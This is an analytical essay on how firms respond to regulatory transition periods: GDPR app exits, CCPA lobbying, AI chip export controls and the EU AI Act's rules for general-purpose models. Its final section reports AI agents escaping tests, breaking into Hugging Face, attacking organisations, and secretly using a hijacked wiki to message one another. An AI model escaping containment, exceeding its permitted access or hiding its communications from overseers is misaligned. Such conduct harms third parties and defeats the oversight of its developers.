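*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter until autumn 2017, and 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018. About 200,000 new apps entered the store each quarter until mid-2017, and about half as many did by late 2018.

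Their model predicts that developers will abandon some new apps before the GDPR applies, but withdraw some existing ones only when it does. Suppose a developer in late May 2017 is considering an app that costs €20,000 to build and should earn €1,000 a month for two years. The total of €24,000 makes the app worth building. If the GDPR will cut income to €800 a month from the second year and compliance will cost €2,000, the app earns only €19,600, and the developer drops the idea a year before the law applies. The owner of a finished app that earns €100 a month has no reason to withdraw it early. Once the GDPR applies and income falls to €80 a month, another year would bring in €960, less than the €2,000 cost of compliance, so the owner withdraws the app.

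So the model implies that exits should jump at the application date and new launches should fall beforehand. The quarterly totals fit both predictions. But in *Response* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, computer scientists at Oxford, used daily counts to show that the jump in exits began before the application date. On 29 March 2018, 116,654 apps disappeared from the store, and another half a million had gone by the end of April. The total then held steady until 19 May, and fell by a further 750,000 by October. Nearly half of the losses therefore came well before the application date, when owners of finished apps still had no reason to leave. The quarterly totals combine the April losses with any that the GDPR caused.

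Kollnig and Binns attribute most of the fall to Google, which began removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about that time. Apple's store had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues also report that 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared in the year after the GDPR began to apply, compared with 38 to 50 per cent of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia. They took this to mean that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would explain the pattern more simply.

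Apps that asked for sensitive information, such as contacts or location, were nearly twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that asked for none. The GDPR would be expected to have this effect, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. A survey of 650 German developers in October 2019 gives more direct evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the law did lead developers to withdraw some apps, though probably far fewer than a third.

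The fall in new apps is more interesting for studying transition periods because it began in the second half of 2017 and appeared in both stores. Google's stricter reviews cannot explain the fall in Apple's store, but Apple also began rejecting apps built from templates in 2017. The main regression puts the later fall in entry at 47 per cent but shows little decline before May 2018, so the evidence for an early decline comes from simple counts. Some developers probably held back in anticipation, but neither team can tell how many.

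### Late guidance and late regulators

The text of the GDPR was final in 2016, but its practical meaning was still unsettled. National regulators published their final guidelines on consent in April 2018, about six weeks before the law began to apply, so a publisher that redesigned its consent banner in 2016 would have been guessing how regulators would interpret the rules. Foreign websites had to wait until November 2018 for guidance on what counted as targeting people in the EU.

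The regulators were late because they lacked resources and legal powers, which the long transition period should have given governments time to provide. They had asked for money and staff to arrive during the transition, before the law applied. IAPP (2017) reported that half a year later the British and Dutch regulators were publicly appealing for more. A Reuters survey in May 2018, carried by Insurance Journal (2018), found that 17 of the 24 authorities that replied lacked the funding or the legal powers to do their new job. Many governments had not yet updated their own laws. Most of the authorities planned to wait for complaints instead of looking for violations.

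Large companies spent heavily on preparing during the two years. Most small ones seem to have done little until the last months, and many websites changed only what visitors would see. Since nine in ten British businesses had changed nothing after a year and a half, a one-year transition with guidance published at the start would probably have prepared them better than two years with guidance at the end, though larger companies would have lost some useful time.

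### California passes a law in a week

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for a campaign to put a strict privacy measure before California's voters in November 2018. Business groups feared both the measure and being unable to change it once it passed. The legislature can amend its own laws by majority vote every year, but it can amend a measure passed by voters only within the limits written into that measure. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his measure if the legislature passed a privacy law first. Lawmakers rushed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) through in a few days, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 28 June 2018, as Patterson and Copeland (2019) recount in *2019 Amendments to the California Consumer Privacy Act*.

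The CCPA lets Californians find out what a business has collected about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. It was due to apply from 1 January 2020, about 18 months after signature. Economists working for the state's Attorney General estimated that businesses might spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance. Almost everyone with an interest in the law tried to change it, because of the expected cost, the drafting errors in the text and the two legislative sessions left before it applied.

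The first changes came within three months. Business groups asked for more time, and the Attorney General, Xavier Becerra, objected that he could not write the regulations by the original deadline. In September 2018 a new law gave him until July 2020 to write them. It also barred him from enforcing the Act until six months after his final regulations or 1 July 2020, whichever came first. In effect, enforcement would start half a year after the Act began to apply.

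*CCPA Update* (Hutnik, Schneider and Mon, 2019) describes the 2019 campaign as lasting nearly a year. Companies across the country were watching, but the big structural changes they had heard rumours of did not happen, according to Manatt's *Final 2019 Amendments to the CCPA Head to Governor's Desk* (2019). The table lists the main proposals of both years.

| Proposal | Main supporters | Result |
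|---|---|---|
| Delay enforcement to July 2020 | Business groups, Attorney General | Passed, 2018 |
| Exempt data about employees and job applicants | Employers | Passed for one year, 2019 |
| Exempt data about contacts at other businesses | Business groups | Passed for one year, 2019 |
| Exempt data used for targeted advertising | Advertisers | Rejected, 2019 |
| Exempt data used in loyalty programmes | Retailers | Rejected, 2019 |
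| Let people sue over any violation | Attorney General, consumer groups | Rejected, 2019 |

Industry therefore won time and temporary exemptions but did not change the core of the law. Even the employee exemption was a compromise, because employers had wanted to exclude employee data altogether but still had to tell staff what they collected, according to The National Law Review's *California Legislature Adopts Five Amendments to CCPA, But Largely Rejects Industry Efforts* (2019). The bill on business contacts, which also corrected errors in the Act, passed by 79 votes to none in one house and 40 to none in the other, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1355* (2019). AdExchanger, a trade publication on advertising technology, judged that most of the successful amendments had faced little opposition.

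Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amendments on 11 October 2019, one day after Becerra published his draft regulations (Hunton, 2019). Businesses then had less than twelve weeks before the Act applied. In March 2020, more than 60 trade groups and companies asked Becerra to postpone enforcement because of the pandemic. He refused and began enforcement on 1 July, six weeks before his final regulations took effect.

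Firms prepared for the CCPA while lobbying to change it. In the IAPP's 2019 survey, 80 per cent of American privacy professionals named the law as a key part of their job, before its amendments were final. Firms that had built tools for the GDPR could reuse them, and in November 2019 Microsoft promised to extend the CCPA's rights to customers throughout the United States. Trade associations did much of the lobbying for their members, so a company could contribute to the campaign and prepare at the same time.

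### The campaign for a federal law

American companies had mostly opposed a general federal privacy law, but after June 2018 many asked for one, provided it replaced state laws. That September, executives from Amazon, Apple, AT&T, Google and other companies told a Senate committee they wanted a single national standard. The US Chamber of Commerce published its own principles the same month. A year later, 51 chief executives wrote to congressional leaders with a similar request.

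Their argument had some merit, because fifty different sets of rules would be expensive for an online business to follow. But most of the proposals that companies supported were weaker than California's Act. Firms that had failed in Sacramento could still hope that Congress would override the Act, ideally before January 2020. If they thought this likely, they had a reason to postpone spending on compliance.

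Congress did not act in time. Both parties agreed that there should be a federal law, but they disagreed about whether it should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. In late 2019, weeks before the CCPA applied, the senior Democrat and the Republican chairman of the Senate committee published rival proposals with opposite positions on both points. In 2022 a compromise bill passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2. It would have overridden most of California's law, and officials there fought it. The Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, did not bring it to a floor vote. The same dispute over federal override has since arisen over state AI laws.

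Some companies then turned to other states. Virginia passed a milder privacy law in 2021 with industry support, and several states copied it.

### Proposition 24

Mactaggart had given up a ballot measure in exchange for a law that companies then spent a year trying to weaken. In September 2019, as the legislative session ended, he announced a new measure, citing these efforts as one of his reasons. Californians approved it as Proposition 24 in November 2020, with 56 per cent of the vote. The measure added rights over sensitive data and created a separate privacy agency, and most of its provisions applied from January 2023.

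It also limited future amendments. The legislature can still change the law by majority vote, but only in ways that further the law's purpose of protecting privacy. The temporary exemptions for employee and business-contact data lapsed in January 2023 because legislators failed to agree on another extension. Employers that had put off the work in 2019 gained three years but still had to do it.

Proposition 24 also moved the dispute over the rules to the courts and the new agency. The agency finished its first regulations in March 2023, about nine months late. The California Chamber of Commerce sued, arguing that voters had intended to give businesses a full year between final regulations and enforcement. A trial court agreed and postponed enforcement of the new regulations to March 2024, but an appeals court reversed the decision in February 2024. Business groups also pressed the agency over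 its draft rules on automated decisions, which it narrowed before adopting them in 2025.

### Fixed texts and open ones

The firm in the opening example prepared early only if the chance of repeal was under 40 per cent. After April 2016, the chance that the EU would drop or soften the GDPR before it applied was close to zero. Only the European Commission can propose a change to an EU law, and Parliament and the member states must both approve it. They had taken more than four years to agree on the GDPR, and the Commission did not propose loosening it until 2025. In California, by contrast, any legislator could introduce an amendment, and a majority could pass it within a session.

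Some duties were also more likely to change than others. In early 2019, a Californian employer had little reason to expect lawmakers to abolish customers' right to have their data deleted, but good reason to expect some relief for staff records. It made sense to prepare for deletion requests and wait on staff records. A single estimate of the chance of repeal leaves out this difference, and firms that waited on everything were relying on changes that nobody had promised.

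Lobbying over Europe's privacy law was heaviest before adoption, which fits the idea that lobbying is drawn to a text that can still change. The Commission published its proposal in January 2012, and members of the European Parliament tabled nearly 4,000 amendments. In 2013 activists showed that some of these amendments copied papers from companies such as Amazon and eBay word for word. The lobbying did not always work. The Commission had proposed fines of up to 2 per cent of worldwide revenue, Parliament asked for 5 per cent, and the final law allows up to 4 per cent.

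A second proposed European law is a better test, because it involved many of the same companies during the two years before the GDPR applied. In January 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation on cookies and electronic messages, and planned for it to apply on the same day as the GDPR. Publishers, advertisers and telecoms companies lobbied hard against this proposal, which could still change, while companies prepared for the GDPR, which was already settled. Member states did not agree on a common position until 2021, and the Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

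Other differences between the two regions could also explain the contrast. The GDPR's fines were much larger, which made preparing more urgent. American companies had more influence at home, and they could also try to defeat the law in Congress, a second chance that companies in Europe did not have. Most small European firms did not prepare early, even though the text was settled. The settled text did leave companies little to ask for except clearer guidance and money for the regulators, and few lobbied for the money.

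## AI chips: buying ahead of export controls

California gave firms 18 months to prepare for its privacy law, but governments that restrict exports of AI chips usually allow a few weeks or less, because foreign buyers can use the notice to stock up on the chips. Chinese companies have bought early anyway, sometimes before any rule existed.

### What the controls restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, defines these chips mainly by computing speed. The limits cover the main data-centre chips of Nvidia, the American company whose chips most developers use to train large AI models.

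Other controls cover chipmaking machines, especially lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and it has never been free to sell these machines to China. The next best type, immersion machines, shine deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, can still make chips advanced enough for AI by running each wafer through an immersion machine several times.

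| Rule | Made public | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| First US controls on AI chips and machines | 7 October 2022 | In steps, to 21 October 2022 |
| Dutch licences for immersion machines | 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023, with shipments until the end of the year |
| US update | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023, but 23 October for Nvidia |
| US controls on memory chips and more machines | 2 December 2024 | The same day, with some duties from 31 December |
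| US AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | 15 May 2025, never enforced |
| US controls on remote access to chips | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026, with 90 days for existing data centres |

The law firms Steptoe (2022) and Faegre Drinker (2024) set out the stepped dates of the 2022 and 2024 rules.

### ASML's Chinese sales in 2023

The Dutch government said in March 2023 that it would restrict the most advanced immersion machines. The rule it published in June covered the NXT:2000i and later models, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). ASML needed licences from 1 September, but the government let it keep shipping until the end of the year, according to Global Times' *ASML obtains licenses to continue chip tool export to China* (2023). The company expected practically no licences for China from 1 January 2024, according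 to TMTPost's *ASML* (2023). The real cut-off therefore came four months after the rule began to apply.

China's share of ASML's system sales was 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023, 24 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third, according to TrendForce's *ASML's Q3 Orders Plummet 40%, 46% Revenue from China* (2023). Counterpoint Research puts it at 39 per cent in the fourth. Part of the jump in the third quarter came from other customers buying less: Chinese purchases rose from about €1.3 billion to €2.4 billion, while purchases by other customers fell from €4.3 billion to €2.9 billion.

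The South China Morning Post explained the jump as Chinese chipmakers ordering ahead of the controls. ASML (2023) instead told investors that its Chinese customers had placed most of these orders in 2022, and that for two years it had delivered well under half of what they ordered because world demand exceeded supply. It said it sent more machines to China when chipmakers elsewhere postponed deliveries during the 2023 downturn. The financial results ASML (2023) published that day fit this explanation. New orders fell from €4.5 billion to €2.6 billion in the third quarter while sales barely moved, so ASML was mostly filling old orders.

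ASML also said that only 10 to 15 per cent of its 2023 shipments to China were of machines it could no longer sell there. Its Chinese sales roughly tripled that year to €6.4 billion, a rise of more than €4 billion. Even if Chinese firms had bought every restricted machine purely to beat the deadline, those machines would account for less than a quarter of the rise. There was no slump afterwards either, with China's share at 49 per cent in each of the first two quarters of 2024.

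Neither point rules out anticipation. Buyers could not know where the controls would stop, so they had reason to stock up on unrestricted models as well. In September 2024 the Dutch government did extend its licence requirement to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i (ASML, *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement*, 2024). Sales could have stayed high in early 2024 because buyers were trying to beat the next rule. Some of the 2022 orders may have been precautionary too, because Washington had been tightening limits on SMIC since 2020. Still, the 46 per cent figure mostly reflects late delivery of older orders, so it is a poor measure of how much Chinese firms rushed to buy in 2023.

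Shortly before ASML's grace period was due to end, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for two advanced models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

### Nvidia and the cancelled window

In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to a summary by Data Center Dynamics (2023), about $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800 chips due that year, and $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. Nvidia had designed the A800, a slower version of the A100, to stay within the 2022 export limits. The buyers feared that Washington would soon restrict the A800 too.

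The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls on AI chip exports on 17 October 2023, in a rule due to take effect 30 days later. By then, Chinese orders for Nvidia chips for 2024 exceeded $5 billion. Nvidia had finished its 2023 deliveries and was trying to ship some of the 2024 orders before the rule took effect, Fortune (2023) reported. On 23 October, the government told Nvidia that the rule applied to it immediately. BIS had imposed an early start date on the company before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

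According to Reuters (2023), Nvidia did not say why Washington had moved the date. The most likely reason is that the company was trying to deliver chips early. The change took away 25 days of delivery time. If $5 billion of orders were spread evenly over a year, 25 days of deliveries would be worth about $340 million, and Nvidia was hoping to deliver faster than that.

The cut-off was abrupt. Nvidia told investors that China and the other restricted countries had supplied 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue in recent quarters. In the next quarter, China's share was in the mid-single digits. The loss hardly affected Nvidia's earnings, because chips were scarce and it could sell them elsewhere.

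The same thing happened in 2025 with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. Liu reports in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Chinese companies ordered at least that amount of H20s in the first three months of the year, ahead of a possible ban. In April the US government told Nvidia, again with no notice, that it needed a licence for the H20. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the chips in the quarter before the order took effect and wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. Most of the orders therefore never became stockpiles. Three months after the order, the government said it would grant licences.

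It is hard to say how much of this buying was in anticipation of export controls. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, worldwide demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply. China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue was fairly steady up to October 2023, which suggests that Chinese purchases were growing about as fast as everyone else's. But Nvidia was rationing chips, so its sales reflect what it chose to supply rather than what Chinese firms wanted. In early 2025 the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap and capable models, also raised demand for chips to run them. The threat of a ban probably affected the timing of orders more than the total.

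### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, and gave firms 120 days to comply, the longest notice of any American control on AI chips. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and introduced the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves (Steptoe, 2025). Eighteen close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, could have bought almost none. Most other countries would have faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though trusted companies and governments could have obtained more.

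Nvidia attacked the rule at once, saying it would weaken American competitiveness. Oracle, which rents out computing power, had criticised it even before publication. Microsoft asked the new administration in February to drop the caps but keep the security standards for data centres, arguing that customers in capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. But Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked the government in April to keep the rule and to lower the number of chips that buyers in capped countries could get without a licence.

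The rule included only 10 of the EU's 27 members among the favoured allies, and the European Commission also protested on the day it came out. In April, seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw it.

Buyers in capped countries had reason to take delivery before 15 May, but few could have moved their orders forward because Nvidia had sold out its newest chips about a year ahead. Preparing for the rule also looked unwise, since a new president hostile to his predecessor's rules had just taken office. Lobbying cost less, and it succeeded when BIS announced on 13 May, two days before the start date, that it would not enforce the rule. The same day, during President Trump's visit to Riyadh, Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 chips to Humain, a state-owned AI company in Saudi Arabia, one of the capped countries.

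After the announcement, the rule stayed in the regulations, but officials had orders not to enforce it, as Baker McKenzie told its clients. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes confusion over which parts of the rule still applied, because some had restated older guidance. BIS formally removed the rule only on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the announcement.

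During that time, officials disagreed about what the law was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported in June that an 18-month gap in enforcement might have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. Trump officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. BIS had confirmed on 31 May that sales to any company with a Chinese parent required a licence, wherever that company was based.

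### What the stockpiles did to the controls

Early purchases softened the first effects of the chip controls. In November 2023, weeks after the cancelled window, Tencent told investors that it had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its main AI model. Baidu said its reserves would last one to two years. Both companies had a reason to reassure investors, but DeepSeek's results show that chips sold before the ban could still train a competitive model. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China only until October 2023.

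Chips lose value quickly because each generation is much faster than the last, so a 2023 stockpile matters less every year. Lithography machines, by contrast, last for decades. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported an estimate that 270 ASML machines in China can make 7-nanometre-class chips. But @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous writer on chipmaking, puts the number of advanced machines in operation at about 350 in *Lithography War*. If both counts are roughly right, nearly all of the stockpiled machines are already in use. Many were also models that ASML could legally sell at the time, so the narrow scope of the early controls helped Chinese chipmakers as much as the advance notice did.

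The memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC are a clearer case of hoarding. They reportedly hold enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. They do need machines. CXMT's new plants, for example, would more than double its output, Reuters reported in July 2026. But few firms would normally buy equipment three years ahead. Storing a €60 million machine for three years would cost about €9 million at 5 per cent annual interest, which makes sense only for a firm that expects to lose its supplier.

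That fear is reasonable. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing immersion machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it. While Congress debates the bill, every Chinese chipmaker has a reason to buy now. A ban on servicing would reduce the gain from buying early, because the machines need ASML's spare parts and engineers. America's tax on CFC stocks similarly reduced the profit from hoarding refrigerant.

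### Why a sales ban can start overnight

A firm can obey a sales ban by not shipping, which takes no new staff, tests or documents, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already runs a licensing system for any exceptions. American law also exempts export controls from the usual requirement to consult the public before making a rule, and BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Delay also does direct harm, because nobody can recall a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre.

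The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), allows more time for duties that require new procedures than for limits on exports. It restricts sales of chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters needed licences from the day of publication, with a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way. Data centres already serving such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. They have to trace who ultimately owns each customer and add up the computing power it uses, sometimes across several sites. The threshold is low, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

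The 2023 rules contained a similar exception. While Nvidia lost its window, a temporary licence let some manufacturers keep sending parts to Chinese suppliers until the end of 2025, giving them time to find other suppliers. The licence took effect on 25 October, more than three weeks before the rules it eased (Baker McKenzie, 2023).

If Washington drops the delay before a rule takes effect, exporters lose contracts they had planned to fulfil lawfully, and buyers learn not to wait for a published rule. Chinese buyers placed their large orders of August 2023 and early 2025 before any official text appeared, so there was no formal delay for Washington to cancel. Nvidia's delivery speed limited those purchases.

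## The EU AI Act: rules for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose AI models need time to comply with the EU AI Act because it requires documents, tests and new procedures, whereas chip exporters can comply with a ban immediately. Legislators gave the developers a year from August 2024 to prepare, then a second year without fines.

### The duties and their dates

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025). Anyone who supplies such a model in the EU must document how it works for regulators and for firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Under the copyright policy, the supplier must identify and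 respect notices that authors and publishers use to opt their works out of data mining (European Parliament, 2026). The Act exempts most open-source developers from the documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The risks include chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

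All these rules have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under Article 111(3). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), but could not use it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

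### When an update counts as a new model

Developers update their models every few months, so the value of the two-year exemption depends on whether an updated model counts as the old one. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, in which the developer trains it on a huge body of data to give it general abilities. If the same developer changes the model afterwards, for example by training it further on reasoning problems, it still counts as the same model, even after release.

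Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and releases it in May 2025. In December it uses another 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train the model to solve harder problems. The December version counts as the same model, so it keeps the 2027 date. If the developer had instead started a new pre-training run, it would have had to comply on release. An outside firm that used the same 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train the May model further would also have become the provider of a new model, because the guidelines set the threshold for outsiders at a third of the original training compute, which here is 10^25 operations.

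This is generous to the original developers, who made much of their progress in 2025 through training done after the pre-training run. Outsiders also have difficulty checking it, because developers rarely disclose which releases share a pre-training run. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, argued in late 2025 that OpenAI had not widely deployed a new full-scale pre-training run since GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. If that is right, OpenAI might be able to argue that some models it released after the deadline count as older models, which have a later compliance date.

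### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out its safety duties in only a few lines and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which developers could follow until formal standards existed. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the Commission did not publish the Code until 10 July. It published its guidelines on 18 July and the form for the training-data summary on 24 July, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Developers therefore had the final Code for 23 days before the duties applied, and the form for nine.

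Developers, publishers and governments lobbied over the Code while its drafts were still open. The US government urged European governments to reject it, and in early July a group of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Similarly, with Europe's privacy laws, companies lobbied hardest over the proposal that could still change.

The finished Code has three chapters. Signatories to the transparency chapter fill in a standard documentation form. Signatories to the copyright chapter agree not to bypass paywalls when they collect data from the web. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories write a framework stating which risks they will not accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model. They report cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within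 fifteen, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No large Chinese developer did. Meta refused in July. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright rules.

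The Commission offered signatories of the Code a simpler way to show compliance. It would mainly check whether they followed the Code, and during the first year it would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. It can also take the Code's commitments into account when setting fines. Meta and other non-signatories had to show in other ways that they met the same legal duties, and could expect more questions from the Commission.

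The benefit of signing was small in the first year, since nobody faced fines then. But signing also required little extra work from the leading American developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published their own safety frameworks before the drafting began, and much of the safety chapter builds on that practice.

### Model releases around the deadline

If developers wanted the exemption for older models, releases should have bunched in July 2025. These are twelve of the main releases from June to September.

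| Release date (2025) | Model | Developer | Days from 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | o3-pro | OpenAI | 53 before |
| 17 June | Gemini 2.5 Pro, general release | Google | 46 before |
| 9 July | Grok 4 | xAI | 24 before |
| 11 July | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 22 before |
| 28 July | GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 5 before |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google | 1 before |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 3 after |
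| 5 August | gpt-oss | OpenAI | 3 after |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 5 after |
| 21 August | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 19 after |
| 19 September | Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 48 after |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 58 after |

Six of the twelve models came out before the deadline and six after, in periods of almost equal length. The even split is weak evidence that developers did not rush releases. If they had brought two of the six later releases forward, the count would have been eight to four, and a split at least that tilted towards the early period would occur by chance about one time in five. The result also depends on which models are counted. Alibaba updated its Qwen3 models in late July, and including that release would tip the balance slightly towards the early period. Some entries, such as o3-pro, were versions of models already on sale, so their developers had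 little to gain from releasing them early.

The three releases of 5 and 7 August are more informative than the count. One of them, GPT-5, was OpenAI's most important release of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI launched after the cutoff, though they could probably have launched a few days sooner if the exemption had been worth much to them.

The exemption was worth little because a developer must comply for its next model anyway. In the opening example, complying cost 6 million and launching early cost 3 million. Suppose 5 million of the compliance cost covers one-off work, such as writing a copyright policy and setting up a testing process, and the other 1 million covers the documents each model needs. A developer that releases a model every six months and rushes one out before the deadline saves the 1 million and delays the 5 million by half a year. At 10 per cent interest, the delay is worth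 0.25 million, so rushing saves 1.25 million but costs 3 million. By contrast, a truck bought in 2006 stayed exempt for its whole working life, and its owner did not need another one six months later. Developers had even less reason to rush because there were no fines until August 2026.

Developers do not seem to have kept any major model out of Europe that summer because of the Act. The clearest cases of withholding are older and have other causes. From 2024, Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama models, which handle both images and text, excluded EU users, and Meta blamed uncertainty over European data protection law. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives European software teams an American example of a sudden loss of access, the US block on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

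### What developers published before enforcement

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticised it in public. On 20 August, about three weeks after signing the safety chapter, it published a report on the model and a new risk framework. The Code may have prompted this, but so may the criticism. Most of what signatories write under the safety chapter goes to the AI Office in confidence, so the public cannot see whether the reports improved.

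The training-data summary is easier to judge because the Act requires developers to publish it. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for all summaries published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major developer, although many of them had released new or updated models since August. The form is six pages long, so lack of time cannot explain why companies that release models every few months had not published one in five months. A more likely reason is that a list of sources would help the writers and publishers who are suing AI developers over copyright, and there was no penalty for failing to publish one.

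Comparisons of signatories with other developers show little effect from the Code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, described the Act's effect on transparency so far as "minimal". It attributed this partly to the absence of fines and partly to the Code's late publication, halfway through the index's scoring. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6, and the other 21 averaged 26.3.

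Nearly all of that small lead came from documents on how customers may use a model, where signatories scored 63 per cent and non-signatories 47. Signatories were mostly companies that sell access to models over the internet and need usage policies for commercial reasons. Non-signatories did better on information about training data, probably because many of them were research groups that release their models openly. Neither comparison can separate the effect of signing from the effect of the kind of company that signs. But if signing had made the large developers much more open about their data, some sign of it should have appeared in the scores.

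### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

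The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explained the choice of companies in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal requests. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect those models from theft and how much access they give outside testers. Others got no questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. A company that does not answer gets a second request and can then be fined. Cornelißen points out that a false or incomplete answer can also lead to a fine.

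Attention soon shifted to safety incidents. In July OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also taken over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts.

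OpenAI filed an incident report on the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires a report without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident. The Code's deadlines may not have applied, since nobody has shown that the agents stole or damaged anything. The AI Office depended on OpenAI to notice and report the problem, but outside researchers found it.

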